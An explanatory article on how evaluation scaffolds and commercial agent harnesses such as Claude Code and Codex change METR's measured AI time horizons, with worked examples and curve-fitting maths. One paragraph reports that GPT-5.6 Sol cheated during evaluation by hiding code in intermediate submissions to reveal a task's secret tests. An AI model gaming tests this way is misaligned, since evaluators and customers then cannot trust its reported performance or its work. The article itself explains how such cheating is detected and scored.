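# How evaluation scaffolds and commercial agent harnesses affect measured AI time horizons

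## What a time horizon measures and what a harness adds to a model

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files, instead of writing a single reply. Its time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person needs for that task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for more than 30 models.

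METR measures a model's time horizon by running the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages the text it reads and runs its loop of actions. The result is usually reported under the model's name. Companies that sell coding agents put the same models into their own harnesses, with different tools, instructions and limits. A horizon measured in METR's harness may therefore overstate or understate what the same model can do in a product.

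### From human working times to a horizon

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the result. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of its contractors' times on successful attempts, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For some others, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the agents, but they have little or no background on each task. A two-hour task is therefore two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who already knows the code may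 need much less time.

An agent then attempts each task several times. It tends to succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and to fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth falling curve (a logistic curve) to these results to predict the chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, defined the same way, is shorter because the agent has to succeed more reliably. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

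A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary with the company that hosts the model and with the agent set-up. Running overnight does not show that an agent has a ten-hour horizon. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand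 people could do them in parallel. The long tasks METR has in mind are closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

That choice of task gives a first reason to expect the harness to matter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length because agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. The harness helps keep a long sequence together. Whether a better harness lengthens the horizon has to be tested, because the model could account for nearly all of an agent's success on long tasks.

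Any such effect also has to be fairly large before a single horizon can reveal it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote, in a post METR published nine months later, that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The same should hold for one model in two harnesses, so comparing the harnesses directly on identical tasks is far more informative than comparing two horizons from different publications.

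The measured time horizon also depends on the set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using the new tasks and new evaluation infrastructure. The horizons shifted somewhat, generally within the earlier confidence intervals, and changing the infrastructure accounted for a relatively small share of the shift.

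*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, dated 20 November 2026, evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research and development. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review.

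Some figures still in circulation come from the older suite. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It warned against taking the number literally because the suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. In May, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

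### One small task, with and without a harness

Suppose a shop has a script that adds up a month of sales from a spreadsheet file, and the total comes out too low. The task is to repair the script so that its tests pass. (The example is invented, and much easier than most of METR's tasks.)

A bare model takes in text and returns text. Given the instruction alone, it can list common causes of a low total. If someone pastes in the script, it can propose a corrected version, which may be right. It cannot open the spreadsheet, change the file on disk or run the tests to check its correction. A person would have to do these things and paste the results back in.

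The harness takes over that work, beginning with tools. It describes actions the model can request, such as reading a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

One such exchange is rarely enough, so the harness runs a loop. At each turn it calls the model with the record so far, and the model picks the next action. The model reads the script and finds nothing obviously wrong. It runs the tests and gets a total that is too low by several thousand. It opens the first rows of the spreadsheet and sees that large amounts contain a comma, as in "1,200", and that the script skips every row it cannot read as a number. It changes the script and runs the tests again. The total is now too high, because the shop writes refunds in brackets and the script still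 skips those. A second change to the script fixes that.

The record grows with every turn, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context limit. If the agent prints all 50,000 rows of the spreadsheet, the rows may fill the available space and push out the instruction. The part of the harness that handles this, called context management, may shorten long outputs or drop old ones. It may also use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so the agent can continue past its context limit. If the summary omits the bracketed refunds, the agent has to look for the same fault again. Some harnesses also start subagents, which are separate model calls or loops that do part of the work, such as searching the spreadsheet, and return only the finding to the main agent.

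Memory here means information that the harness keeps outside the text the model is currently reading. It can be as simple as a notes file with the line "amounts contain commas; refunds in brackets", which the agent can reread after a compaction or, if the harness allows it, in a later job. Memory hardly matters on a ten-minute repair, but on a task of many hours it may determine whether the agent builds on its early findings or repeats the work that led to them.

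Finally, the harness needs a stopping rule. The agent may end the task by submitting an answer, or the harness may end it when the agent reaches a limit. A poor rule can make a capable model perform badly. For example, if the harness treats any reply without a tool request as the final answer, a message that only describes the model's plan will count as its answer. If the harness never prompts the agent to submit, the agent may keep editing a script that already works until it reaches the limit.

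That allowance is the token budget, the most text an agent may read and write in one run. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent makes its final submission or reaches a limit. METR launches six independent runs per task, with limits on tokens and time, then checks whether the token budget was sufficient. It checks because, in the raw score, a run that ends when the tokens run out looks the same as one that fails because the model lacks the ability.

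A resubmission, by contrast, is another answer within the same run. Six separate runs with one answer each let an evaluator estimate how often the agent succeeds, while one run that allows six answers and counts any correct one gives the agent six chances at a single success. If each attempt were independent and had a 30% chance of success, the agent would succeed in about 88% of such runs (1 − 0.7⁶). The real gain should usually be smaller because attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5's results suggest this, since it failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. Still, a horizon from runs that allow resubmission measures something different from one that counts only first answers, even with the same model and tools.

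### Three quantities that one figure might stand for

A reader could interpret a model's reported time horizon in at least three ways. It could describe the model in a common harness, used for every model in the comparison. It could describe the model in the best harness anyone has found for it. Or it could describe the product customers use in their own work, which is the model inside a production harness such as Claude Code or Codex.

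The common-harness horizon is useful for comparing models, especially for tracking a trend over several years, because the harness stays the same while the models change. It is less useful for finding the limit of a given model. A harness that works well for one developer's models may offer tools in a format that another developer's models handle badly, which lowers their scores because of a problem their customers would never encounter.

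The best-harness horizon comes closer to what the model is able to do, so evaluators who worry about dangerous capabilities have good reason to want it. Finding it takes elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools, budget and harness to get the model to perform as well as it can. The result depends on how good the search is, and someone else may later find a better harness. An evaluator who tries ten harnesses on the test tasks and reports the highest score has also partly selected for luck. Choosing the harness on separate tasks avoids this, but the harness that scores highest on a small trial set may not be the best on the full test set.

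METR's figures fall between these two. For each new model, METR uses a small development set of tasks to choose a suitable evaluation scaffold (a harness that an evaluator uses to run a model on test tasks). The options include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. METR then adjusts for spurious failures and moves to the larger test set. This process lets the harness vary between models, but it is far more limited than an open-ended search for the best one.

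A product may perform better or worse than a measured horizon suggests. A developer can tune its harness to its own model and revise it every week. A customer can correct the agent partway through a task, whereas METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person. Both would let the product complete longer tasks. But the product may do worse if the vendor caps tokens to control costs or makes the agent ask permission before risky commands. Customers also bring work that depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and they may reject a result that passes every automatic test. METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

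Scoring can make these quantities differ even when the harness stays the same. METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had run in its ReAct harness. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Counting such runs as successes produces a longer horizon than counting them as failures, but the extra hours are of no use to a customer who wants working software.

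Comparing records from real use with a time horizon therefore requires care. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, reports an estimated 46% success rate in October for the company's agents on internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours. A METR evaluation uses different tasks, different software and a different way of judging success, so the harness is only one possible explanation if the two results disagree. To isolate the harness's effect, an experimenter has to change only the harness and keep the model, tasks, token budget and scoring the same.

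## How evaluation scaffolds and commercial harnesses are built

METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers doubt the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, and a model might achieve more in those. METR described all four harnesses when it tested this possibility. They differ in how many model calls go into one action, how much instruction the model receives, and whether the builder expected a person to be watching.

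*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides a harness into six parts: the interface through which the model observes its surroundings, the context manager, the control loop, the set of available actions, the store for files and other state, and a layer that verifies work and enforces rules. As METR describes them, ReAct and Triframe differ mainly in the control loop. Codex and Claude Code have fairly simple control loops but add more to the other parts.

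### ReAct and Triframe

ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting", is about the simplest harness that works. The model takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, as in the loop that repaired the shop's sales script. ReAct has no separate planner or reviewer, so the model does any planning in its own text and checks its work only if it decides to run a test. Before METR moved to its current evaluation software, it used a scaffold called Modular, which it considers very similar to ReAct.

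The simplicity helps with measurement because a bare loop contains little that could favour one developer's models, and an evaluator can usually trace a failure to a particular decision by the model. But the loop does nothing to correct a bad decision, so if the model misreads an error message at step 10, nothing prompts it to reconsider at step 40.

Triframe adds a round of deliberation before every action:

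1. An adviser, which is a separate subagent, works out a strategy.
2. Several actor subagents, running in parallel, each propose a next action.
3. Several rater subagents, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The harness executes the highest-rated proposal and discards the others. The cycle then starts again with the new result.

In the shop example, one actor might propose rewriting the code that reads the spreadsheet, while another proposes printing the rows that the script skips. The raters would ideally choose the second, because it shows what is wrong before anything changes. The agent never applies the rejected rewrite. Filtering out bad proposals this way matters most when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting data or using up a limited number of tests.

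However, the raters compare proposals before their results are known. If the same model plays every role, as it must for the result to describe that model alone, the raters also share the actors' blind spots. More proposals may not help if it never occurs to the model that the shop writes refunds in brackets. Triframe's parallel proposals give the agent several candidates for its next step, but the agent still follows a single path and gets no feedback from the grader on which candidate was right, so they are not a form of resubmission.

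With one adviser, three actors and two raters (numbers chosen only for illustration), Triframe makes six model calls per action, while ReAct makes one. If every call reads the same record of the run, Triframe uses about six times as many tokens per action. It then has to avoid enough wasted actions to offset the extra tokens, or the evaluator has to allow a larger budget.

METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). METR thinks the design suits reasoning models in general, and it has not specifically optimised Triframe or ReAct for any model family. However, in its preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

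### Codex and Claude Code

Of the two products, Codex is closer to ReAct. METR describes it as a simple loop that takes actions in sequence, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. The editing tool matters because an agent with only a command line has less reliable ways to make changes. It can rewrite a whole file to change one line, which uses tokens and risks altering something else. It can also run a search-and-replace command, which may change nothing, or too much, without warning. A good editing tool changes only the intended lines and returns an error if it cannot find them. An agent making a repair across 20 files can benefit from this many times.

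Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search a codebase or plan its next steps. Triframe forces a round of deliberation before every action, however trivial, while Claude Code lets the model decide when extra help is worth the tokens, so the benefit depends on how well the model decides. A search subagent might read 50 files and return one paragraph. This keeps the main agent's record short, but the main agent then relies on that paragraph instead of the files.

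Both products give the model much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds do, including instructions to use to-do lists on long tasks. A to-do list keeps the plan in view after the record has grown long. A ReAct agent could also write one with almost no overhead, but its loop includes no reminder to do so.

The products have features for customers who return to the same project day after day. In their 2025 versions, Claude Code read standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, and Codex read them from one named AGENTS.md. The shop's developer could note there that refunds appear in brackets, and the agent would have that information at the start of every later session. Both products could also compact a long record and stop to ask the user's permission before certain actions. The companies revise these products often, so the details may have changed.

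An agent can behave oddly when a harness designed for interactive use is run without a user. METR found that GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex with a short report offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR thinks the model did not realise it was in a fully automated evaluation, and that the lack of any dialogue may have put it in unfamiliar conditions. Such an offer is harmless if the work is finished, but stopping halfway to ask a question hurts performance because nobody will answer.

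Each company has also optimised its harness for its own models, and a company can tune a model for its harness too. OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding in Codex. METR thought it plausible that this version would use the harness much better than the GPT-5 it had tested, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double. Guo and colleagues describe a wider pattern of co-evolution, in which developers use records of past runs to update the model and the harness together. A customer may therefore have both a different harness and a slightly different model from those in a published measurement.

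Companies also build harnesses for unattended work. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of its Labs team describes trying to get Claude to build complete applications without human intervention. That work grew partly out of an earlier Anthropic harness for long-running coding agents. So a developer's best harness for a long autonomous task may not be the one that most of its customers use daily.

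Evaluators also run the product somewhat differently than a customer would. For its comparison, METR took existing versions of the Claude Code and Codex agents that work with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left, and retries for requests that timed out. METR called these wrappers "rough around the edges" and thought that minor changes, such as prompts against giving up early, could moderately improve performance. A "Claude Code" result in this setting therefore reflects the product's loop, tools and prompts running inside an evaluator's wrapper without a user.

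### One debugging task in ReAct and in Claude Code

METR's typical multi-hour task is one in which each repair reveals a new problem. Suppose a theatre's booking system sometimes sells the same seat twice, and an engineer new to the code would need about five hours to repair it. A load test, which simulates 500 people buying at once, reproduces the problem. The agent may run it only ten times. (The example is again invented, but several of the mistakes in it come from runs that METR inspected.)

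The system has three faults. It checks whether a seat is free against a copy of the data that may be several seconds old. Even with fresh data, two people who pay at the same instant can both pass the check. When a payment is slow, the system retries it and sometimes makes a second booking.

When a ReAct agent looks for the relevant code, it searches the files itself, and the text of every file it opens goes into the record. Much of that text is irrelevant, and it makes every later turn longer. In Claude Code, the agent can instead send a subagent to find where the system checks for free seats. The subagent may report the right file in two sentences, which helps. But it may also have seen the code that retries payments and left it out of the report because it wasn't asked about payments. A ReAct agent that had opened the same code could still use it three hours later, provided the record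 had not overflowed and the model noticed that the code was important.

**Making a plan.** Claude Code's prompt leads the agent to write a list: reproduce the problem, correct the availability check, run the load test, submit. The list makes the agent less likely to forget the test, but it allows for only one fault. In one run METR inspected, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and realised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good. It submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggested that the model might have a strong drive to tick off items and an aversion to unticking them. A ReAct agent has no list that could keep it following a bad plan, but it may lose track of what it set out to do.

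As METR describes them, neither harness has a special mechanism for rationing a scarce resource such as the ten load tests, so the agent has to remember the limit from the instructions. In multiple runs of a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, METR saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code use up most of its queries through an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. An agent that made the same mistake here would have perhaps two load tests left for three faults. METR does not show that Claude Code caused the mistake, and a ReAct agent could write the same script. In Triframe, a rater would at least have had a chance to prefer a more careful proposal.

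**Recognising a second fault.** After the first repair, double bookings fall from 40 to 6. To work out whether the repair was incomplete or something else is wrong, the agent needs the earlier figure and the details of what it changed. By this point, the length of the record is also a problem.

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and a plain ReAct loop sends the model the whole record every time. The model reads 200,000 tokens at turn 100 and about 10.1 million (2,000 × 5,050) over all 100 turns. If all of these tokens count towards a budget of 8 million, the agent runs out at turn 89. A harness that compacts the record to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000 would need about 5.3 million tokens for the same 100 turns. The agent might therefore reach the third fault only with compaction. But if the summary records only that the agent "fixed the availability check", the agent may lose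 the evidence that the first repair was partial.

**Asking for permission.** The second repair changes how the system writes to its payments database. In a customer's office, Claude Code might ask before running that change, and the person who answers might mention that the payment company often takes 30 seconds to respond, which would reveal the third fault. In an automated evaluation, the wrapper has to approve such requests itself or turn them off, or the run stalls. The permission request can therefore make the task much shorter for a customer without changing the measured horizon.

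**Deciding to stop.** The third fault appears only when payments are slow, so a load test can miss it. After a clean test, the Claude Code agent has ticked the last item on its list and may submit. The ReAct agent may also submit, since its loop contains no instruction to look further. Even a correct repair can be marked wrong because of how the harness passes on the answer. METR looked at tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces. It rescored those runs.

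Claude Code has more features that could help on this task, but several of them also add new ways to fail, and the permission request is useful mainly when someone is there to answer it. This makes it hard to predict from the designs alone which harness would produce the longer horizon. In METR's comparison, neither commercial harness had a clear advantage.

### How METR runs an evaluation

Evaluators first have to get the model working. For unreleased models, METR sets up access controls and debugs any new behaviour in the developer's interface. For open models, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly. The company must also retain none of the data, because most of the tasks are private. Developers sometimes help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning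 it writes before it answers).

METR then chooses a scaffold using the development set and removes spurious failures, those caused by the set-up, before it starts the six runs per task. In March, METR (2026) said it usually makes eight attempts, though the number varies. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

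Version 1.1 of the suite contains 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 very short tasks and five from RE-Bench. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many of the tasks resemble one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. The weighting also limits the effect on the overall result if a harness breaks on one large family. METR had a small problem of this kind in its comparison, when a scoring issue forced it to run both commercial harnesses without the token messages on one HCAST family.

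METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex gives the token limits, which its measurements page omits. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever harness they ran in. Keeping each model's budget the same across harnesses makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it could put a harness at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to do the same work.

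To check whether the token budget is limiting an agent's score, METR plots the score the agent would have had at each smaller budget, counting every unfinished run as a failure. If the curve levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably add little. A sudden rise near the end suggests that the agent was rushing to submit as its tokens ran out. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not level off as clearly as METR wanted, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

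To detect cheating, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people also flag some by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They have to use judgement, particularly where a task's rules are ambiguous, but without this review a harness that made cheating easier could appear to make the model more capable.

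The machines the agents run on also need to stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration alone can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. If one harness gets more computing resources than another, some of the apparent difference between them may come from the hardware.

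Pre-release testing schedules can also leave little time to try several harnesses and tune the best one. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access through Anthropic's interface for ten business days, about as long as a time-horizon evaluation takes when it goes well. It tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research and development, and a dataset that tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary in Anthropic's system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

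As of March, none of the suite's tasks was longer than 30 hours, according to METR, so the suite could not have measured the full benefit of a harness that let an agent work productively for a week. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Much of what a coding harness offers, such as running a test and feeding the errors back to the model, would probably help less on work like this, because no program can check whether a new evaluation is useful.

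### Differences between evaluation and everyday use

Evaluation scaffolds and commercial harnesses differ more in how much is spent on running them than in their design. An evaluator sets a token budget in advance and applies it to every run. With a limit of 8 million tokens per run, 1,000 runs could use up to 8 billion tokens, although short tasks need far less than the limit. A company using agents for its own work can keep spending as long as the results seem worth the money. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. OpenAI's actual costs are lower than these figures if it runs its models for less than it charges customers. Few other employers are likely to allow this much spending.

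The middle column of the table describes Codex and Claude Code as METR ran them. Its entries match those for METR's own scaffolds, except for the tuning.

| | ReAct and Triframe in METR's evaluations | Codex and Claude Code in METR's evaluations | Codex and Claude Code in a customer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present during the run | Nobody | Nobody | Often a user who checks and corrects the work, though some runs are unattended |
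| Who pays | The evaluator, unless the developer donates access | The evaluator, unless the developer donates access | The customer, by subscription or by the token |
| What persists between sessions | Nothing, because each run is independent | Nothing, because each run is independent | The project's files and any standing instructions |
| What ends a run | A final submission, or the token or time limit | A final submission, or the token or time limit | The agent hands back its work, the user stops it, or it reaches a usage limit |
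| Which model family the harness suits | No particular family; METR considers Triframe suited to reasoning models | OpenAI's models for Codex, Anthropic's for Claude Code | The same families, sometimes with a model version tuned for the harness |

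## How a gain in success rate becomes a longer horizon

Experiments that compare harnesses usually report a difference in percentage points. For example, an agent might complete 50% of a benchmark's tasks in one harness and 60% in another. METR's fitted curve can convert this difference into a change in time horizon, assuming the better harness helps equally at every task length. The size of the change depends on how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

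### The curve and the multiplier

For each model, METR fits this curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success on tasks of that length. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The difference log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling. (METR uses natural logarithms of time, which changes the value of β but not the horizons.)

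The curve becomes a straight line if success is expressed in log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log2 h − log2 t)

Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by β. Now suppose a better harness adds the same amount, δ, to the log-odds on every task:

β(log2 h − log2 t) + δ = β((log2 h + δ/β) − log2 t)

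This is the original curve with log2 h + δ/β in place of log2 h, so the harness multiplies the horizon by 2^(δ/β). Because the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon grows by the same factor.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to work out β. At the 80% horizon the log-odds are ln 4, so β = ln 4 / log2(h50/h80). Substituting this gives:

multiplier = 2^(δ/β) = (h50/h80)^(δ/ln 4)

A large ratio between the two horizons means the curve is shallow, so the same δ lengthens the horizon by more doublings.

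### Two examples from METR's original suite

Claude Opus 4.5's horizons were 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) confirms the 50% figure in a note on the measure's limitations. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays 137 and 25 minutes from METR's report. The results below are calculated from these four figures, and METR did not measure them.

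Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% increases the odds from 1 to 1.5, so δ = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. For Opus 4.5, h50/h80 is 10.7 and β is also about 0.405, so the gain offsets about one doubling of task length and the horizon rises from 289 to about 578 minutes. For GPT-5, the ratio is 5.5 and β is about 0.565, so the same gain multiplies the horizon by about 1.6, from 137 to about 225 minutes.

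The formula can also convert a longer horizon back into a gain in success rate. According to a comment in tdko's thread, GPT-5's horizon would be 161 minutes without spurious failures, about 18% longer. If those failures had reduced the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, removing them would have raised the success rate at the old horizon from 50% to only about 53%.

Opus 4.5 had an unusually large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With those ratios, a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the 50% horizon by 1.5 to 1.7.

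These multipliers are uncertain. A comment in the same thread gives a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon. With the 50% horizon fixed at 137 minutes, the multiplier falls from 2.3 to 1.2 across that range. The examples are also out of date. On version 1.1 of the suite, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow, which would have made multipliers like these too large.

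Part of the difference between the two models may also be noise. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve, using the same slope for all models best predicted results on unseen task families. With a shared slope, a given δ has the same multiplier for every model. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's published figures imply a multiplier of about 2.0 for the rise from 50% to 60% with the model's own slope, and about 1.6 with the shared slope.

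### Why ten points do not always mean the same thing

The formula uses log-odds, and a ten-point gain in success rate raises log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9, which gives a δ twice as large as going from 50% to 60%. If the δ from 80% to 90% applied at every task length, it would multiply Opus 4.5's horizon by four and GPT-5's by 2.7.

A benchmark average can change little even when the horizon grows a lot. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are very short and a model completes 95% of them, while the other half are very long and it completes 5%. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds of success on every task, which doubles the horizon for Opus 4.5, raises these rates to 96.6% and 7.3%. The average rises only from 50% to 52%, and applying the formula to that average would give a horizon increase of about 14%.

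### When the harness helps only on some tasks

A harness is unlikely to help equally on tasks of every length. Context compaction does little on a five-minute task, while fixing how the agent submits answers may matter most on short tasks, where it rarely fails for other reasons.

A hypothetical suite shows how much this matters. It has three equally sized groups of tasks, which take people 27 minutes, 289 minutes and about 52 hours. The starting success rates for these groups are 80%, 50% and 20%, taken from Opus 4.5's curve. METR's suite has no tasks as long as 52 hours, but spacing the groups evenly on a log scale keeps the example simple. The table gives the horizons after refitting the curve to each new set of results.

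| What the harness does | Success on 27-minute tasks | Success on 289-minute tasks | Success on 52-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 20% | 289 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Adds 0.405 to the log-odds everywhere | 86% | 60% | 27% | 578 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Helps only on the longest tasks | 80% | 50% | 40% | 660 minutes | 15 minutes |
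| Repairs failures only on the shortest tasks | 95% | 50% | 20% | 426 minutes | 81 minutes |

When the harness helps only on the longest tasks, the 50% horizon more than doubles, although the agent still completes exactly half of the 289-minute tasks. The 80% horizon falls from 27 to 15 minutes, even though the agent does no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two parameters and must become shallower to fit the better results on the longest tasks. METR warned in its January note that gains on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

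The formula greatly overstates the gain in horizon when the harness raises success only on short tasks. If success on those tasks rises from 80% to 95%, treating the rise as a shift at every task length would make the horizon about 14 times as long. Refitting the curve makes it only 1.5 times as long, and even that increase comes entirely from the curve's assumed shape, because success on longer tasks has not changed.

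METR ran a similar test on real data in March, counting every Opus 4.6 attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

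A production harness that fixed only formatting errors could therefore improve an agent yet shorten its measured 50% horizon. But if the fix raised success on short tasks from 90% to 99%, applying the formula to that gain would multiply Opus 4.5's horizon by about 60, to roughly 290 hours.

### Human time and difficulty for an AI

The straight line in log-odds also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log2 t with a flexible curve, f(log2 t), which can rise at different rates but never fall. All the AIs share this curve, so it describes how difficulty for AIs in general changes with human time.

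The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked that the extra flexibility was worthwhile by fitting the models on some task families and predicting results on the others. Their two models did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures, although most of the differences for individual AIs were too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

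With their curve, the new horizon h′ satisfies f(log2 h′) = f(log2 h) + δ/β. A small δ can change the horizon a lot where f rises slowly. For instance, if f rose at a quarter of its usual rate, a gain that would double the horizon elsewhere would multiply it by 16. The 2-to-30-minute range spans only a factor of 15, so a modest harness improvement could move a weak model's horizon across nearly all of it. The longer horizon would be correct by definition, but it would exaggerate how much the agent had improved.

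The effect is small for the strongest AIs, whose fitted curves barely change. The 50% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are also well above the flat region. But their 80% horizons, 25 and 27 minutes, are just inside it, so a slope calculated from only the 50% and 80% horizons may be unreliable. The line also may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's models also estimate each AI's ability directly, on the log-odds scale. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match METR's published horizons. A harness comparison could therefore report the gain in log-odds instead of converting it into minutes. This would not solve the problem of a harness that helps with only some kinds of work, because the models use a single number for an AI's ability on every task.

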